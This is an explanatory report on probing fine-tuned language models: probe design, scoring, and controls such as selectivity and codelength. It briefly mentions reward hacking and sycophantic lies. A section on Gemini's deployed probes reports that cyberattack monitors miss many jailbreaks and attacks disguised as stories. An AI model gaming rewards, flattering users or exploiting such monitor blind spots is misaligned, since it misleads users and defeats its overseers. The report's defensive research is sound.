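# Finding out what a fine-tuned language model has learned: probing and concept-based analysis

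## What a global explanation of a fine-tuned model claims

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into something more specific, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool, or a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The fine-tuned model differs from the original in its numerical weights, but there may be billions of them, and nobody can read them and tell what the training changed. Probing and concept-based analysis are two families of methods for finding out. Both use the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, and both are meant to summarise what the model encodes in general.

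Tests of a model's outputs are not enough to establish what it has learned, because two models can give identical answers but compute them in quite different ways, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They add that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy and reward hacking (earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated).

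### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part adds information from other positions to the vector at each position, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations when "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Pre-training, the first phase of training, adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions on a very large body of text.

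An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position. Layers do not replace this vector; they add to it. If h₄ is the activation at some position after layer 4, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅

where a₅ is the output of layer 5's attention part and m₅ the output of its feed-forward part. Applying the rule all the way down gives h₅ as the initial token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 5 have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is the most common target of probing according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. The additive structure matters to an analyst. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation near the top of the model can carry leftover information on which no later computation draws.

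### The main kinds of fine-tuning

In this report, the base model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. Much of the literature uses the term only for a model that has been pre-trained but not yet fine-tuned. We use it more broadly because developers usually fine-tune in several stages, and someone studying the last stage needs to compare the final model with the one that went into that stage.

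Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the right outputs, which may be written answers, as for a chat assistant, or labels, as for a classifier of film reviews. Preference-based fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is better. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of answers, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference model.

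Reinforcement learning can also run without human judges when a program can check the answers. In one widely used algorithm, described in *WildTrace* (2026), the model produces a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another, usually stronger, model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, call it imitation and report a finding that it improves a model's style and its ability to follow instructions but not its factual accuracy, coding or problem solving.

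Anyone can read a set of demonstrations and guess what a model will learn from them. A reward gives an analyst less information, because it specifies only which answers score well, and many different internal changes could produce the same score.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from several studies that assistant models acquire their knowledge mainly in pre-training. Pre-training also took far more computation than fine-tuning for the largest InstructGPT models, early instruction-followers built on GPT-3. Türkoğlu gives 3,640 units for GPT-3's pre-training, against 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement-learning stage. That fine-tuning adds little is therefore a sensible starting assumption, but the evidence is old. Türkoğlu also reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rewards from automatic checks, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems.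 These scores don't show whether the training added new abilities or only drew out ones the model already had.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation gives the reason a model produced a particular output for a particular input. If the film-review classifier labels "a dull, overlong mess" as unfavourable, one might delete each word in turn and watch how the model's confidence changes. A global explanation, in the terms of Zhao and colleagues, concerns what the model and its components have encoded overall, such as whether the words of a sentence are in their normal order. Deleting words from one review cannot show whether the classifier encodes this.

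The term "global" overstates what these methods deliver. The accuracy of a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations) is an average over a particular collection of sentences, so the claim holds only to the extent that those sentences are typical of the text the model will process.

Zhao and colleagues' survey lists three families of methods under global explanation of fine-tuned models: probing, neuron analysis and concept-based methods. Neuron analysis tries to identify what each number in an activation responds to. Concept-based methods start with a property people can understand, such as "positive adjectives", and measure how much it matters to the model's predictions. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the computation itself, under a separate heading.

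The boundaries between these methods have shifted since 2023. Barez and colleagues list probes among the concept-based methods in their own comparison, and they call an analysis mechanistic only if it intervenes on the model's internals to establish cause and effect. By that definition, a probe qualifies only when its result guides an intervention. Neuron analysis has proved difficult because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe the neurons in a GPT-2 model. The descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Most analysts now treat a concept as a direction, a cluster or a learned feature in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

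The models have changed even more than the methods. The 2023 taxonomy dates from a practice in which developers took a model of up to about a billion parameters, typically BERT or a relative, added a classification layer and trained it on one labelled task. BERT is an encoder, in which every position can draw on the whole sentence, so studies often took the activation at the first token as a summary of the sentence. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* that recent large models are mostly decoder-only and have billions of parameters. In a decoder, each position draws only on the text up to that point. The first token's activation therefore contains nothing about the words that follow, and analysts often use the last token instead. The properties of interest have also shifted, from grammar towards questions such as whether a statement is true.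 Yet *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still introduces classifier probing through encoder-only models such as BERT. Accuracy figures from the BERT period are a poor guide to current models, but the reasoning about what a figure supports still applies, and an old, simple case is a good place to learn it.

### Four claims about one model

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) describe such a case in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to label film reviews as positive or negative. They then trained linear probes, which can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, to distinguish intact sentences from sentences with two adjacent words swapped. When the probes used the average of a sentence's activations, their accuracy in layers 7 to 12 was 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points lower than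 before fine-tuning, depending on the model. In the lower layers, the drop was under one point.

An analyst who says that the film-review model has learned, or unlearned, something about the property "word order is intact" might be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is presence, which means that some classifier can predict the property from the activations. Any classifier counts as evidence, however complex, if it beats guessing on sentences it did not see in training. This standard is too easy to meet. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that leaked into training data, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. Whether two words have changed places is computable from the sentence, so a powerful enough classifier will detect it unless the model has destroyed the information. Success therefore shows only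 that the sentence survives in the activations in some form. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because it shows only that no flat boundary separates the two cases at the chosen layer and position.

A property is more extractable when a simpler classifier can predict it from less data. The evidence for extractability is the score of a deliberately weak classifier, compared with its score at other layers or in other models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is. Mosbach and colleagues also measured extractability. They found that word order became harder for a linear probe to extract, but they say they do not know whether fine-tuning removed the information or only rearranged it so that no flat boundary separates the two kinds of sentence. Their data therefore do not support the claim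 that the model "forgot" word order, which is a claim about whether the information is still present.

To say that a model uses a property is to claim that its output depends on its internal encoding of that property. To show this, an analyst has to change the encoding. For word order, this means erasing or reversing whatever part of the activations carries "word order is intact", leaving the rest alone as far as possible, and checking whether the model's labels for reviews switch from positive to negative. A high probe score doesn't show use, because a probe measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it. Scrambling the words of the review doesn't show it either, because that changes much else in the activations besides the encoding of word order. The classifier could do much of its work without registering word order at all, since "dull" condemns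 a film wherever it stands in the sentence, but this is a guess that the study did not test.

The claim about origin is that fine-tuning introduced the property. Testing it requires the same measurement on the base model, with the same sentences, layer and kind of classifier. The three models already did well on word order before fine-tuning on labelled reviews, and better than on the other two properties tested. A high word-order score from a fine-tuned model alone would therefore not have shown what it had learned from the reviews.

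Even a real difference between the two models can be misread. The direction that represents a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, as Barez and colleagues warn, and an old feature may then be mistaken for a new one. Any further training might also have had the same effect, whatever the data. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on different data helps to check this. Mosbach and colleagues also trained each model to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and this raised the word-order scores in the upper layers. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the drop seen after training on film reviews. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the grammar data set was much smaller (8,600 examples against 67,000).

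If a model uses a property, or a probe can extract it, the property is present in the model. But a model can use a property that no linear probe finds, and it can encode an easily extracted property that it never uses. A claim about origin can concern presence, extractability or use. Fine-tuning might make a property present, make it easier to extract, or connect a property the base model already encoded to the output. "Fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a favourable review" could mean any of these. The last seems the most plausible for a base model that has already processed a lot of opinionated prose, but a probe on the fine-tuned model would give the same high score in every case.

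### What access each method needs

A probe requires activations and labelled examples, and does not change the model's weights. Some other methods also require gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes as its internal values change. Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds requires the ability to overwrite activations while the model runs. Testing whether that information came from fine-tuning requires access to the base model.

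| Method | Activations | Gradients | Base model | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the fine-tuned model | read | no | no | yes |
| Probes before and after fine-tuning | read, both models | no | yes | yes |
| Test of use by changing the encoding | read and overwrite | no | no | usually, to locate the encoding |
| Scoring a named concept | read | yes | only to measure change | example sets for each concept |
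| Clustering activations to find unnamed concepts | read | no | only to measure change | no |
| Learning one dictionary of features for two models | read, both models | no | yes | no |

Word order is easy to label because swapping two adjacent words in a sentence produces an example whose label is already known. Deciding whether an answer is deceptive is harder, and a probe trained on poor labels may detect something that merely tends to accompany deception.

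The larger obstacle is that outsiders often cannot see the activations. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, and a developer who releases a fine-tuned model may withhold the version that preceded it. Without that version, even a good probe cannot show whether the model learned a concept during fine-tuning or already had it. For models that return only text, Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model compares two models' answers to the same prompts, then groups and summarises the differences. It matched a method based on internal features on many dimensions. However, it produces only hypotheses about how the two models behave, and a difference in behaviour does not show which internal encoding, if any, is responsible.

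## Building a probe and reading its score

Suppose an analyst can read a model's activations and wants to know whether the model encodes whether simple factual statements are true. Fitting a classifier to the activations is easy, and most mistakes come from related choices, such as which examples to use and which to hold back for testing.

### Labelled pairs

The analyst first has to define the property, which can be difficult even for "true". *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of LLaMA-2 models, used only uncontroversial statements, so a probe with a perfect score on them might be detecting either what is true or what is commonly believed.

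The next step is to write pairs of examples that differ in the property and as little else as possible. If the true statements were mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about animals, a probe could succeed by detecting the topic. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had a language model write matched true and false statements, about 600 of each for four kinds of truth, including definitions and facts within a fictional world. They then removed the poor and ambiguous statements by hand.

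Even when the true and false statements cover the same topics, a probe might detect which words often occur together instead of which statements are true. "Beijing is in China" is true, for example, but "Beijing" and "China" also often occur together. "Beijing is not in China" contains the same two words and is false, so a probe trained on both sentences cannot use the association to tell them apart. In *The Geometry of Truth*, training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other data sets.

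### Layer, position and pooling

The analyst runs every example through the model and stores the activations, keeping the model's weights fixed. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) points out that if training the probe also changed these weights, it could rearrange the model's representations to suit the probing task. The score would then describe the altered model instead of the one being studied.

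Middle layers are a sensible place to start. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of truth probes peaked there for every model and data set it tested. A common explanation is that early layers have not combined much information from the context and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. The analyst can also fit a probe at every layer and pick one afterwards. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) keeps the probes from all layers and trains a second classifier on their scores. Combining the scores is reasonable for prediction, but the result no longer shows which layer carries the information.

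In a decoder, the activation at the last token can draw on the whole statement. The probe can read either the final word or the full stop after it. *The Geometry of Truth* used the full stop. At the final word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

The relevant words could be anywhere in a long text, so the analyst may prefer to pool, which means combining the activations of many tokens into one vector. Mean pooling averages them and suits a property of the text as a whole. But if only ten tokens out of 10,000 carry the signal, averaging shrinks it a thousandfold. Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate, which preserves a brief signal, but the longer the text, the more likely it is that some irrelevant token produces a large value. Pooling can also change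 the result of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, so the analyst should pool both models' activations the same way.

### Fitting the classifier

Some coordinates of an activation vary much more than others. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts all the coordinates on the same scale. The means and standard deviations should come from the training examples alone, because otherwise information about the test set leaks into the probe. The leak is usually minor, but it is easy to avoid.

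Logistic regression is the default probe. For an activation h, it gives the probability that the statement is true as

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w contains one weight for each coordinate, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of examples and yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to probe for whether a sentence is grammatical, and tunes α on a separate set of examples.

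The penalty matters because activations have so many coordinates. In Ying and colleagues' study, the largest model's activations have 8,192 coordinates, while most kinds of truth have about 1,200 statements. With more coordinates than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on those examples is worthless as evidence.

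A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of each class, μ₀ and μ₁, and scores a new activation by its position along the line between them:

s(h) = (μ₁ − μ₀)·(h − m), where m = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2

A positive score puts the example in the second class. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the class means are (1, 1) and (3, 2). The direction is then (2, 1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). For a new activation (2.5, 1), the difference from the midpoint is (0.5, −0.5). The score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, so the probe assigns the example to the second class.

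This calculation ignores how widely each class spreads around its mean. Suppose that within each class the two coordinates vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. A gap in the first coordinate is then weaker evidence, so we divide each part of the direction by the corresponding variance and get (0.5, 1). The same point now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25, which moves it to the first class. Linear discriminant analysis generalises this correction by multiplying the direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Standardising the coordinates has a similar effect, so it can change how a difference-of-means probe classifies a point.

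Logistic regression is usually the better choice when the analyst only needs predictions. Ying and colleagues chose it after comparing it with difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression and another linear method scored highest, and a small neural network did worse. Difference of means is more attractive when the analyst wants the direction itself, for example to add it to the model's activations. If some unrelated property also varies in the data, logistic regression may tilt its direction to cancel that property out. This improves classification, but the direction no longer runs straight from "false" to "true". *The Geometry of Truth* found the two methods similarly accurate on the statements it used to test this, but the difference-of-means directions changed the model's outputs more in seven-eighths of the conditions.

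An attention-pooled probe learns how to pool and how to classify at the same time. For a text with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, its score is

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ) + b, with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the token contributes. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the probe reduces to mean pooling. Attention pooling is worth trying when the relevant tokens could be anywhere and there are enough examples to learn both vectors. Unlike logistic regression with a penalty, it isn't guaranteed to have a single best solution, so training from different random starting points can produce different probes.

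### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) trained a probe to predict an item's position in a list of 20, where guessing is right 5% of the time. If 99% of the prompts in a data set are harmless, a classifier that labels every prompt harmless is 99% accurate.

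AUC (also written AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, because the probe gets the two middle statements wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises accuracy to 75%, so the low accuracy is partly due to the choice of threshold.

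An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing layers, but acting on a probe's output requires setting a threshold and knowing the error rates at that threshold.

### Choosing on the training data, testing on new groups

An analyst who fits a probe at every layer and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer, so some of that score is luck. The usual remedy is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data. The analyst splits the examples into, say, five parts, fits a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The analyst picks the layer with the best average score and only then uses the test set.

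*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) did this for five models, with Python code as input. For each model, it used cross-validated AUC to choose the layer, one of four pooling methods and one of three penalty strengths. On 152 held-out samples, the selected probes were 72–77% accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were 49–52% accurate, about the level of guessing. This gap is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that information can be present in the activations without appearing in the answers. The differences among the five probes could be due to chance, because with 152 samples an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

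How the analyst splits the data can also affect a probe's score. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, each prompt listed 20 objects in boxes and so supplied 20 examples. A random split of the examples would have put items from the same prompt in both the training and test sets, and a probe could have scored higher by learning quirks of that prompt. The study instead tested on separate prompts, and repeated the procedure eight times with fresh ones. For similar reasons, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) kept all trials built on the same passage together when splitting the data in one of its experiments.

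Holding out a whole kind of example is a stricter test. The probes of Ying and colleagues had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and they transferred well among five kinds of truth. On sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user, the AUC fell to about 0.55. A random split of the original statements would have given no warning of this. (The team chose its layer by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, so those transfer scores may be slightly too high. The sycophancy result does not have this problem.)

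A single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one of them, which is evidence that the model has a common encoding of truth across these cases. The probes trained on narrower data had learned directions that did not carry over. One of these was trained on prompts that told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. Its AUC on ordinary statements was about 0.28, far enough below the 0.5 expected from guessing to suggest that it had learned something related to truth, with the sign reversed.

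### From image classifiers to parse trees

Linear probes were first used on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of a network to predict what an image showed. The probes' error in ResNet-50 fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

Later layers hold information about the image in a more usable form. They cannot contain more of it, because each layer computes its output from the one before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code leaves nothing out, but nobody could read it quickly enough to escape the lion. Their probes measured what this report calls extractability. They also found that an untrained network's random layers reduced the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so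 a good score does not by itself show that training produced the encoding.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which predicts a label for a word or phrase within a sentence, or for the link between two of them. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the probe has to label Mary as the one who does the pushing. It receives only the vectors of the words being labelled, so anything it can tell about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. On eight tasks, the paper compared each model with word vectors that contain no context. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the probe finds. For the larger BERT model, context raised the score for labelling phrases from 69.0 to 87.0. On one test of finer aspects of meaning, such as whether a participant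 was aware of the event, the score rose only from 81.6 to 84.1. The probe was a small neural network, which makes these scores weaker evidence of extractability than scores from a linear classifier would be.

Both methods predict labels one at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model encodes a sentence's entire parse tree, the diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right beside it. The structural probe learns a matrix B for which

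‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

Training minimises the average absolute difference between the two sides. Connecting the words with the smallest possible total distance then gives an approximate tree. A second version predicts a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model, but not for their baselines. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, says this shows that the models encode syntax in a form this probe can extract, which is not quite the same as having learned syntax. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the method to current models, using a matrix B that reduces each activation to 64 numbers.

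### Long inputs and shifted data: the Gemini probes

Companies now also use probes to monitor their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work. A monitor can use an elaborate classifier because it only has to predict well, but measuring extractability still requires a simple one.

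The team trained the probe on activations from halfway through the model, using short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations. The test set included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request could come before, after or in the middle of a large amount of ordinary code. It also included jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past a model's safeguards, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

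The simplest probe was linear and used mean pooling. A second linear probe used the peak of a running average that favours recent tokens as its score. The others first passed each activation through a small neural network. One used attention pooling, while MultiMax used only the highest-scoring token instead of attention weights. The rolling-window probe computed an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and took the highest. The last probe came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score.

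| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
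| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Mean pooling failed almost completely on long attacks, as one would expect when a short request sits among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Attention trained on short prompts did little better. Kramár and colleagues say that attention pooling triggers too often on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks. Probes that take a maximum caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms. The rolling window kept both kinds of error low. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

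None of the designs handled disguised attacks well. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and the linear probe that missed the fewest of these attacks also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Any overall ranking depends on how much each type of error counts. In the team's weighted error rate, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. On this measure, AlphaEvolve's probe scored 2.5%, the rolling-window probe 2.6% and the mean-pooled linear probe 6.2%. One variant of the rolling-window probe scored 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the uncertainties are wide. These results don't support the paper's claim that this variant outperformed all the prompted language models.

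Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public data sets with Gemma-2 9B, a smaller open model, drawing the training and test examples from the same source. The attention probe had a median AUC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression in earlier work and 0.81 for the team's own linear probe. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. An analyst who gets a low score from a linear probe should therefore refit it with a standard logistic-regression routine before drawing conclusions about the model.

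## Checking that the score comes from the model's representation

A probe's high score on held-out examples may reveal little about the model. With enough parameters and training data, the probe can learn the task itself from whatever the activations contain, including the identity of each word. The labels may also follow a surface cue in the text, such as a particular word, that any classifier could find without a language model. These two problems need different controls, and a probe can pass the controls for one but fail those for the other.

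### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for the first problem by giving the probe a task that the model cannot have learned. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. The word keeps that tag in every context, so "run" might always count as a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

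Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using 45 tags:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task. The control task showed that the large network could memorise arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary. Shrinking its hidden layer lowered its score by a tenth of a point on the real task and by twelve points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it barely changed the large network's selectivity.

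Suppose an analyst probes a model fine-tuned on medical notes for the category of each medical term, such as drug, symptom or body part. A large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the control labels, a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe scores 94% on the real labels and 71% on the control labels, a selectivity of 23 points. The large probe could have reached 97% mostly by memorising a list of terms, so its score is poor evidence that the model encodes the categories. The linear probe's 94% is better evidence, because a linear probe reached only 71% when it had to memorise the labels.

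Many medical terms, however, belong to the same category in every context, so a probe that can identify the word already has most of the information it needs to predict the real category too. It would therefore be wrong to report 23 points as the part of the score that comes from the model. A more direct check is to split the data by term, so that no term in the test set appears in training.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is too powerful. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe had to predict which word each word depends on in the parse tree. A neural network probe scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on the corresponding control task, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Some of the neural network's extra accuracy may reflect structure that the simpler probe could not extract, but we can't tell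 how much from selectivity alone.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy also depends on the model's activations. A logistic-regression probe scored 48.8% on a part-of-speech control task with activations from trained GPT-2, but 35.8% after they replaced the model's weights with random ones. Changing the weights should not have affected the score if the control task measured only the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity can therefore fall because a model's activations make word identity easier to read. An analyst who compares selectivity before and after fine-tuning should report both task accuracy and control accuracy, since the difference alone does not show which of them changed.

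Assigning random labels to words does not work as a control when each example is a whole statement. If no statement appears twice, the labels a probe memorizes in training do not help it on the test set, and its control score will be near chance however large the probe is. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position. Its probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment, in which researchers copy the activation into another run. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes scored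 higher than this second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clearer gap between real and control probes on small algorithmic tasks. Its control shuffled whole label sequences among the inputs, which preserves any pattern that depends only on position. On a parity task, where guessing is right half the time, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

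### Untrained networks

Another baseline tests whether the model's training contributed to the score. The analyst runs the same examples through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then trains the same kind of probe on its activations. If this probe does nearly as well as the original, the original score is not evidence that the model learned to encode the property. Probes on random layers can do surprisingly well, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits.

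Hewitt and Liang ran this baseline by placing an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on the untrained network scored 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so the two barely differed in accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on identifying words.

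The baseline score depends heavily on which weights the analyst randomises. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, including the word vectors, and the accuracy of a logistic regression probe on parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.6%. Trained word vectors already contain much of the information a part-of-speech probe needs, so a baseline that keeps them is much harder to beat. Such a baseline tests only whether training the later layers helped.

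Even if a probe scores much higher on a fine-tuned model than on a random network, fine-tuning may have had no effect, because pre-training could account for the whole difference.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this difference in bits. A hypothetical sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender would need to communicate all the labels, which is lower when the probe learns quickly.

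If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. At first there is no trained probe, so the sender communicates the first block of labels without one. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue to the end. The total, called the online codelength, is

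L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels, which would cost 1,000 bits without a probe. An analyst compares two representations, A and B. After training on all 1,000 examples, a probe on either one is 95% accurate on a separate test set. The codelengths might look like this:

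| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits with A | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 60 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | | 300 | 600 |

A hundred examples are enough for the probe to make useful predictions with A but hardly help with B. The property is easier to extract from A, although the final accuracies are equal.

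Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, their neural-network probe was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Codelength, where shorter is better, gave the opposite ranking, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the control labels. In the first layer with context, the gap widened to 96,000 against 515,000 bits.

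Codelength also distinguished a trained network from a partly random one more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger part-of-speech data set, accuracy was 97.8% for a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors were random. Codelength was about 50% longer for the random version (294,000 bits against 192,000). Accuracy was also less stable, because changing the random seed used to train the probe could change which of ELMo's two upper layers scored higher, while their codelengths stayed well apart. A second method, which directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the codelength, gave similar results.

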